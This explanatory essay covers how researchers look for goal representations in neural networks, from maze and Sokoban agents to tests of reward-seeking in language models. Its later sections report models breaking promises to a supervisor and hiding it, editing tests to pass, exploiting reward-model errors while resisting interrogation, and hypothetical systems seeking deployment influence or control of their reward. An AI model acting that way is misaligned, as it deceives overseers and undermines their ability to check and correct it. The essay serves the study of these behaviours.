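All of this takes for granted that the system already represents things such as parcels and pallets, and that its goal then attaches to some of them. Amir, Niv and Langdon reverse the order. If a goal g makes an agent indifferent between two probability distributions over experiences, the agent has no need to tell them apart, so they count as the same state:

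S_g = Δ(H)/∼_g

Here H is the set of possible sequences of observations and actions, Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over H, and ∼_g means "equally good according to g". In Amir and colleagues' example, six routes lead from someone's home to the park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. Abel and Ho describe a related effect in planning, where a driver who knows every bike path in town ignores the paths because cars can't use them.

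For the parcel robot, this means that if its goal is a "yes", photographs and parcels that both earn one can belong to the same category. The robot might then have no representation that distinguishes them, and we would be looking for more precision than its goal has. The goal would still have an external object, but a coarsely defined one.

But a network's categories don't all come from its goals. A network trained to predict text or measurements learns many distinctions before it has any use for them, such as those that helped researchers detect that a diamond was missing despite falsified measurements. Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework takes the possible observations and actions as given. Goals seem more likely to sharpen some existing distinctions and blur others than to create them all.

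### Moods

Moods are the standard counterexample to Brentano's claim that every mental state is directed at something. Searle argued in 1983 that someone can be anxious or elated without being anxious or elated about anything. Philosophers who defend Brentano's claim, often called intentionalists, have several replies. Tim Crane suggests that a mood is directed at the world in general, so that to a depressed person everything looks pointless. Michael Tye holds that moods represent the condition of one's own body. Angela Mendelovici proposes that an objectless mood represents a quality such as scariness without attributing it to any particular thing.

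A simple reinforcement learner's temperature may be the closest thing it has to a mood. Temperature is a number T that controls how random the learner's choices are. The learner picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value. If it has two actions to choose from, with values of 1 and 0, it picks the better one about 88% of the time when T is 0.5 and about 62% when T is 2. In a delivery robot, a higher temperature changes how it makes all its choices, from deliveries to charging, but isn't directed at any of them.

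An intentionalist could reply that the temperature T represents how unpredictable the warehouse is. That is reasonable if training has made T rise when the warehouse changes and T helps the robot because of this connection. If T is just a number that an engineer set once, there seems little reason to say it represents anything. But if the intentionalist is right, the temperature still has only descriptive content. It carries information about the robot's surroundings but doesn't specify anything for the robot to bring about. Even if every state in a network were about something in this sense, some of what training put there would still not be a goal with an object.

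## Goal representations found in game-playing networks

If a network contains a state that directs it towards something, engineers should be able to find that state among its activations. The parcel robot's parcel signal and delivery state are hypothetical, but researchers have looked for real states of this kind in networks that play simple games, where they can control all of the network's input and rerun a level as often as they like.

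### Finding a state and then changing it

The search often starts with two inputs that differ in one respect. The engineers show the robot's network two images that are identical except that the mat is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and record all the activations for each. Only activations that differ between the two images could represent the mat's position. In an image-processing network, activations are arranged in grids called channels, and every entry in a channel responds to the same pattern at a different place in the image. If a channel tracks the mat, a patch of high values moves across its grid as the mat moves across the image.

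When no single channel clearly tracks the mat's position, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the position from the network's activations. A probe might succeed by computing the position itself instead of reading it from the network, so careful researchers compare it with a second probe that gets only the raw image.

Later layers may ignore an activation even if it tracks the mat perfectly, so the next step is to change the activation while the network is running. Engineers can set it to zero (ablation), add something to it (steering), or copy in its value from another run (activation patching, also called resampling). Suppose the mat is on the left in image A. The engineers run the network on A but replace one channel's values with those from image B, where the mat is on the right. If the robot now turns right, the channel affects which way it turns. They then repeat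 the test, replacing B with image C, where the mat is on the left but the pallets have moved. If the robot still turns left, the turn probably depends on the mat's position rather than the pallets' positions.

### The mouse and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used both steps on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it receives a picture of the whole maze at every time step. It controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares.

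When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it and headed for the top right. In some mazes it reached neither. In CoinRun the coin was always in the same place, but the cheese's position varied during training, so a mouse that ran to the corner would often have missed it. Training therefore favored looking for the cheese, but the network still learned something that sometimes leads the mouse past it.

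The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner part at a single place, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a square and with the cheese outside the training area, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
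- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Being visually close to the cheese seems to matter in itself, which is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps affects how soon it eats. The cheese's closeness to the corner also matters. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

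Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The figures fit that description, but they also fit a single ranking of places, in which cheese matters less the farther it is from the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose high values moved with the cheese. They then replaced the values in all eleven with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

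A second measurement, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, gave weaker results:

| Channels replaced | Average change in move probabilities, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position makes a difference only in the top row, as it should. But replacing the cheese channels changed behaviour somewhat even when the cheese hadn't moved, so those channels probably carry other information too. The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

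These tests changed the cheese's position but never replaced it with another object, so they can't show whether the channels respond to cheese or to anything yellow. They may respond to anything yellow, since in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem. A simple check would be to put a yellow gem in the maze and read the eleven channels.

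### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues next tried writing a false cheese position into the network. They changed only one activation in cheese channel 55, setting it to 5.5, which is higher than real cheese usually makes it. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to each target square. If the target is n steps away and the network gives the correct moves probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

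(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The score is an average probability per step, so long and short routes can be compared. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step route without a wrong move or pause only 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after some wandering.

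Scores fell sharply as the target got further from the route between the starting corner and the top right, although the edit improved on the unedited network at every distance. Scores were also lower in larger mazes. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating, that editing the eleven channels would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also follows the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

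### Channels that point the wrong way

A later analysis of the same network examined its last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose a move. Several channels there each correspond to a direction of movement. When the values in channel 121 add up to a large number, the mouse goes up, and when those in channel 73 do, it goes right.

In mazes where channel 73 had a strong signal at a decision square, the cheese lay to the right 98% of the time if it was in the training area. If the cheese was elsewhere, it lay to the right only 33% of the time, and in the other 67% the top right corner did. The mouse went right in 98% of mazes in both cases. The layers that use this signal were therefore working as they had in training, but the signal often indicated the direction of the corner instead of the cheese.

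The analysis also included an ablation in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%.

It is hard to say what such an arrow is about. On Millikan's theory, it probably means that the cheese is to the right, since that is why following it led to reward during training. On that reading, it is now wrong two times out of three. Reading it as pointing towards the top right would better predict the mouse's route.

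### Belief or desire

A reader of the maze experiments asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. A false street sign can send a hungry person down the wrong road without changing what they want. Likewise, setting one of the channel's activations to 5.5 might make the network represent cheese where there is none without changing its goal.

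Much of the evidence suggests that the maze-solving network represents cheese at a particular location rather than a general wish for cheese. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and subtracting its activations with the cheese absent. Subtracting this vector at every later step reduced the median probability of the mouse turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding it had almost no effect, although it should have made the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese if it represented a general wish for cheese. A vector calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector changed the mouse's behaviour in the same way as hiding the cheese.

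The patching results support the same conclusion. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, just as it often ignores real cheese that far from the top right corner. If the copied values had given the mouse a goal of reaching the bottom right, it should have gone there.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place that depends on the cheese. In this sense, changing where the network registers cheese is one way of changing its motivation. Another added that the various cheese channels seem to set off pursuit under slightly different conditions, so each activates a slightly different tendency. The descriptive reading of the signal still seems better, because other parts of the network determine whether the mouse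 acts on the signal at all. The replies would be convincing if the signal led straight to movement, as the hen's food call does for her chicks in Millikan's example.

The reader pointed out, and the researcher agreed, that editing a more capable agent's beliefs would not reliably control it. For example, no false belief about location would make a robot put the red balls in the blue basket if it did not have that goal.

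An experiment could separate how a network represents the cheese's position from how it represents the cheese's value by varying the two independently. Suppose engineers train a new mouse in mazes with blue or red walls, and the reward for reaching the cheese is 10 in blue mazes and −10 in red ones. The network needs information about the cheese's position in both kinds of maze, but has to use it differently. The engineers would then look for a state that tracks position and a state that tracks value, and edit each one alone.

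| Edit | Blue maze | Red maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to the cheese | Avoids the cheese |
| Position state moved to an empty square | Goes to the empty square | Avoids the empty square |
| Value state copied from the other colour | Avoids the cheese | Goes to the cheese |

Moving the activation in a channel like number 55 should attract the mouse in blue mazes and repel it in red ones if the channel is a belief about position, but attract it in both if the channel is a wish to reach a place. Even a clear result would be open to some dispute, because the value state might be a prediction that cheese brings reward in blue mazes rather than a desire for cheese. Butlin raises the same difficulty about DQN's estimates when discussing directive content.

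Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the maze network. Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar devaluation test for language-model agents, which changes only an outcome's value. They warn that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone would reveal little and the test depends on editing the agent's internal states. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports separate edits to belief and desire channels, but in a model that observes other agents and predicts where they are going, so the edits change the model's representation of another agent's goal.

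The maze network's activations may also contain no desire for cheese. Patching and probing detect only what varies between inputs, and cheese had the same value in every maze the network was given, so training did not favor activations that track whether cheese was worth having. The network's tendency to approach cheese could lie entirely in the weights that connect the cheese channels to the arrows. A desire is more likely to appear in the activations of an agent whose target changes during a game.

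### Heist: an agent whose target changes

A follow-up to the maze study used Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers until it almost always succeeded.

The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, although the researchers had expected separate channels for each object, like the cheese channels. They had the agent walk one route through a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end. A channel's average activation rose and fell along the route in nearly the same way each time, but the whole curve was higher for some objects and lower for others.

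This suggested a crude form of steering, in which they added the same number to every activation in a layer. They tested it in a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and no locks. Editing the last convolutional layer gave these results:

| Number added | What the agent collected first |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key, 93% of the time |
| +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key, 52% |

The agent still navigated competently, so the edit seems to have changed its target rather than its map of the maze. This makes the result a better candidate for an edited desire than anything in the cheese experiments.

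But a change in the agent's beliefs could also explain the effect of steering. During a normal game, the activations in this layer start out strongly negative and rise as the agent picks things up. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number therefore makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next, so the agent may be acting as if it already had the blue key. The researchers don't know why subtracting a number makes the agent more likely to pursue the red key, and they can't predict which target a given number will produce. They also caution that steering may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

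Their other intervention used activations closer to normal values. In an unedited game, the strongly negative regions correspond to the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do, and they fade as it collects each object. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the remaining arm, regardless of which objects were in the edited arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. The negative values thus seem to mark places still to be visited, which is closer to an instruction than a record of where the keys are. But the zeros can equally well be read as a description of places where nothing is left to do.

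The unedited agent collected the blue key first in the cross-shaped maze, even though the maze had no locks and the agent could have walked straight to the gem. Its goal may be about keys as well as the gem, or the agent may just be following the order it practised in training. Most of these results come from one network at a single stage of its training.

### Sokoban: plans that start from the targets

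In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. It can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Two groups have studied networks called DRCs, which carry activations over from one time step to the next and run through their layers three times before each move. The networks learn by reinforcement without being given a model of how boxes move.

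Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes changed when they ran into an obstacle. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps.

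They then built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Using directions the probes had learned, they edited the activations to remove the short route from the plan and suggest the first step of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

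| Layer edited | Agent walked the long way | Agent pushed the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing. The successful edits changed the agent's route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Ward requires a directive state to reach the same outcome through different behaviour, so something in the network other than the edited plan was still guiding the agent towards that outcome.

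In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of this type plans. They labelled its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store future moves. A high value at some square in a "box goes right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Editing the channels for box moves changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using probes. They explain that probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan.

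The network builds a plan in roughly this order:

1. Its filters detect boxes and targets in the picture and switch on the path channels next to them.
2. Other filters extend these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

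### Whether the target squares are things to be reached

Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, though some mark boxes or the agent. On their own, they look like the cheese channels, a map of what is where. But the network starts paths at the targets and works backwards, and signals from the target squares stop a path from running past them. A wall's position affects the plan only by blocking it. So the targets serve as destinations in the planning process.

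That role comes from the filters, whose weights stay the same in every level. The activations record which squares are targets, and the weights turn any such square into an endpoint for a path. Researchers could test this by writing a false target onto an empty square, but if the agent pushed a box there, the edit would probably just have given it another false belief, as in the maze. Reversing the filters that start paths at targets would be more revealing. If the agent then kept boxes off the targets while the target channels still marked them correctly, the edit would have changed the agent's goal without changing its map of the level. This may be feasible, since Taufeeque and colleagues have strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

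The ablation results don't settle how much the target channels matter. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels. But because targets are always visible, the network could immediately recompute a channel that marks them from the current picture, whereas a half-made plan would be lost.

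Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimisers exist, meaning learned systems that search for ways to achieve their own objective. They argue that the path channels also serve as a learned measure of value, since these channels carry positive signals from targets and negative ones from obstacles, and the agent takes the strongest path. This measure differs slightly from the training reward, which each step reduced by 0.1, because the path channels don't represent a path's length. The agent tends to take short paths only because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

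The evidence that the network searches is strong. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and whether the network has one is more debatable. It represents targets, moves and the strength of competing paths, but the researchers describe no representation of the finished condition, with every box on a target. The network's preference for short paths shows that a network can reliably favour something without representing it as a goal. Its preference for boxes on targets could partly work the same way.

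### Language-model agents and robots

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since looked for goals in a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They had it navigate to a goal square in grids written as text. A probe with one hidden layer could reconstruct an approximate map of the grid from the model's activations. Even in 15×15 grids, the probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average.

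The map helps separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of interest in the goal. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map. In those cases the agent may have been heading for where it took the goal to be. But this interpretation relies on the probe. When the researchers patched activations to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once, not if they edited single layers where probes had worked.

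This agent was also drawn to keys. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it usually took the one with the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games. The Heist agent was not trained on text, so it could have learned to pursue keys only by playing.

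Engineers have begun to use steering on robots that act on camera images and written instructions. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses it to restore the performance of fully trained robot controllers when a task changes in unfamiliar ways. An edit that makes a robot succeed more often may improve how it aims or grips without changing its goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes read the link between an instruction and the scene from a robot controller's activations with over 99% accuracy, and the fault lay later, in the part that produces movements. A parcel robot could have the same fault, with a clear parcel signal that doesn't affect how its wheels move.

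## How researchers test what language models are aiming at

Researchers could move the cheese in a maze and see whether the mouse followed it. The possible aims of a language model that writes software are harder to distinguish. It might be trying to do what the user asked, to act as its developer wishes, or to get the approval of whatever program, person or model grades its work. A good grader rewards what users and developers want, so on most tasks all three aims lead to the same code.

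Adding training levels with the coin moved helped with the CoinRun agent, because an agent that ran past the coin got no reward. But a model that aims at the grader's approval can avoid that kind of mistake. If developers add tasks in which an old trick fails, the model can work out what the new grader rewards and do that. It then gets as much reward as a model that cares about the user, so training does not penalize its aim.

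### What a model's own reasoning leaves open

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. According to the paper, the model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

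A model that sides with a user over a grader may still be aiming at the grader's reward. One model reasoned that it should follow users' preferences because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

Models can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning the grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but they aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42%. Even when a model does mention the grader, its reasoning often moves between several possibilities, and it is hard to tell which one led to the action.

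Højmark and colleagues ask what a model would have done if it had held different beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call the model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. They use "grader" to mean whatever supplies the training reward, the scorer of a test, or a program that monitors the model in use.

The researchers tried the easiest way to change a model's beliefs, which is to write in the prompt that the grader likes one style of code and users like another. This worked on models that they had instructed to please one party above all else. With other models, the results depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared, and the models often ignored it unless the researchers also told them to think about it. The researchers suspect that capable models recognise the conflict as a test. They also distrust this method because it showed no increase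 in reward-seeking between an early and a late version of o3. This second reason is weaker, since much of the evidence for such an increase comes from the method they prefer.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their preferred method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, changes a model's beliefs through training. A language model writes thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers that treat an invented claim as true. About 4,600 of them might say that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. One of these, a screencast script, says that solutions written this way have a 96% pass rate. Another 4,600 documents say that users prefer ordinary loops.

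The researchers train one copy of a model on both sets of documents and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Then they give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions. They keep examples of an AI system adopting either style out of the documents, because the model might just imitate them.

The second party addresses a problem in the early experiments, which changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model started writing comprehensions, but only because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. In the same way, a model devoted to its users might copy the grader's style because it assumes users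 like it too. Documents saying that users prefer the opposite rule out that explanation.

Write G for the grader, D for the other party, f for comprehensions and ¬f for loops. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader rewards them and D prefers loops. The second is the rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. Here are three imaginary models:

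| Model | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Leans towards users | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Likes comprehensions anyway | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last row shows why testing one copy wouldn't be enough. Both copies write comprehensions 90% of the time, but if we saw only one, we might think it was trying to please the grader.

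A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. The gap in the first row becomes about 1.7. On this scale, a rise from 89% to 99% is about 2.5, while a rise from 50% to 60% is only about 0.4.

Besides comprehensions, the researchers used two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices affects whether the code is correct. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. The researchers gave each party almost exactly the same amount of text.

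### What happened over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, versions of a model that OpenAI saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

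On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. The estimated probability that the gap grew between the first and last checkpoints was 1.000 in all three comparisons. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

The averages combine tasks with quite different results. The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but it probably shrank on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, where the probability of growth was only 0.171.

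The later checkpoints might just have remembered the documents better. All four recalled them well when asked directly, but the last one mentioned them more often while it worked. The researchers repeated the analysis using only transcripts in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each comparison with the grader. But on ten of the tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's transcripts, and on several it left none.

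Another difficulty remains because the o3 checkpoints, when they mentioned the documents, almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In one transcript, the model recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, forgot that the leadership liked double ones, and used single ones. A model that remembers only one side of a conflict hasn't chosen between the two. The gap therefore reflects both how readily a model thinks of the grader and how much weight it gives the grader when it has everyone's preferences in mind. Only the second looks like a preference, though both could lead to the same behaviour in practice.

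A model might also produce the word "grader" more readily as it gets better at programming, because grading has more to do with code than leadership does. The researchers suggest testing this by replacing the leadership with Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Which quotation marks a model uses matters little, so the researchers ran a second version of the test about honesty. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

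The model then had to finish a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. These are the rates at which each copy made the promise and broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

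In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered that the tests would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise and used the tool anyway, without telling the user. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in another task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report to regulators.

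When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty (right-hand column), the late one broke its promise less often than the early one. An ordinary honesty test with a known grader could therefore have made the late checkpoint look more trustworthy.

This experiment is better evidence of a preference than the one about coding style, at least in transcripts like the one above, where the model considered both parties. But the documents described situations much like the test, and they seem to have made honesty more salient overall. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises less often after training on the documents than the original checkpoint did.

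### Checking the method on models with known aims

The researchers tested whether the grader gap measures what it should by training three models from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained one to please graders, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples showed gpt-oss-120b acting on behalf of one party, and the researchers rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own wish.

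On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the model that aimed to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The method did less well with the model that aimed to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three kinds of task. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and training reduced this tendency without fully reversing it.

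A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, by whatever means, and both models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference agrees with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more.

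The synthetic documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the increase suggests that these models had learned something broader than one trick. When the researchers merely asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b which style each party preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. Instead, it tried to search a code repository or the web, apparently for a file with the answers, though it had access to neither.

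### What the gap can't show

A model may pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or only to avoid being retrained, as in deceptive alignment. The grader gap would be the same in both cases. The two models might behave differently only when approval no longer affected what happened to them.

The gap also doesn't show which link in the causal chain the model is aiming at. The documents describe what the grader rewards, so a model could respond to them because it is aiming for a high score, favourable weight updates or just success by the task's standards.

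The method assumes that researchers can change a model's beliefs without changing its aims, but one result suggests that the beliefs a model states can depend on whom it aims to please. The model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred comprehensions and the leadership preferred loops. When the researchers asked about the law, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. After training only on the documents about the law, it was right every time. A closer look at the failures found that in 18% of its answers, the model recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's because it thought the leadership would like that.

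Most of the tasks were also short. The researchers needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe, so if the method found no gap in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model was indifferent to graders or the documents hadn't worked.

### Goals that lie close to reward

Suppose a model does care about something near the end of the chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several likely candidates. A goal is "fit" in this sense if the behaviour it produces is the kind that training and the developer's later choices preserve. The essay describes three idealised types:

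- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward for its current attempt at a task.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants whatever will reinforce the single action it is taking.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work once the developer puts a model into use.

In the warehouse, the last type would add a link to the causal chain, the engineers' decision about which controller to install.

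The argument from the variety of training tasks supports all three as much as it supports reward-seeking in general, because each is a simple goal that applies to every task. None needs the extra reasoning of a schemer, which seeks reward only because that serves a long-term plan. If training never uses the part of a network that stores the plan, that part may weaken. But the essay concedes that this point about unused parts also counts somewhat against influence-seekers, because their readiness to give up reward to stay in use would rarely matter during training either.

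The first two types usually behave alike because language models typically get a single reward at the end of a task, which gives every action the same return. The two types behave differently if the developer adds a separate approval score for each action. If an early action would raise its own score by 0.3 but lower a later action's score by 0.5, a system that cared only about the return on its current action would still take it. Such a system might be safer, because it would be very hard to seize power with one action and the system would have less reason to make its actions work together.

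Developers could distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers by truthfully offering the system full control of its weights and training process inside a sealed-off computer. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would expose it. The test works only if the system believes the offer. If the developers retrain the system whenever it accepts, it may learn only to distrust them, or the training may replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

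The grader gap can't distinguish these systems, since they all have reason to care what the grader rewards while its verdict affects them. It might work better on another case from Redwood Research, a hypothetical assistant that sincerely wants to help but that training has led to believe that users want whatever earns a reward. On most tasks it would act like a reward-seeker, but if it learned that users wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, it might do what the users wanted.

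These types are hard to observe in pure form. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current models hardcode the answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. But a model can also hardcode answers out of mere habit, and it may do poor work on tasks that are hard to check because it never learned to do them well.

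Seeing how a model adapts to a new reward would help researchers tell habits from goals. A fitness-seeker mainly needs to update its beliefs about what earns a reward, so a few examples, or even a description it trusts, should be enough to redirect it, whereas a model with a habit would need retraining. The devaluation test for habits relies on the same logic.

It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do where nobody gives rewards. Redwood Research suggests that its other motives might take over, or that it might act as if it were still in training, in case it is. De Blanc's agent had a similar problem when its new model of physics contained nothing that clearly matched its old goal.

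In the extreme case, a system takes control of the reward itself. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated such tampering by language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), and Højmark and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process directly.

### A model that hides what it is after

In any of these tests, the model may be trying to conceal the aim that researchers are looking for. Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) and had four teams investigate it. The model exploited errors in reward models, which are networks that developers train to score answers in place of human raters.

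In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. First they trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as scoring answers higher for film recommendations, chocolate in recipes or needless decimal places. Then they trained it on pairs of answers to the same question to prefer the one that exploited more of these errors. Finally, they trained it to resist questions about what it was doing.

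The researchers left five of the errors out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them. After training, it exploited them too. This suggests that the model was aiming at what reward models score highly, since a model that had learned only a collection of verbal tics would not be expected to exploit errors it hadn't practised. The model generalised less in this way when it was trained only on good answers, without worse ones for comparison.

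Even the model's concealment was consistent with its aim. According to one of the documents, reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws from training. Before the last stage, the model readily attributed its film recommendations to errors in reward models. Afterward, it called them valuable suggestions, and an automated interrogator got almost no confessions from it, even when the interrogator already knew what the model was hiding.

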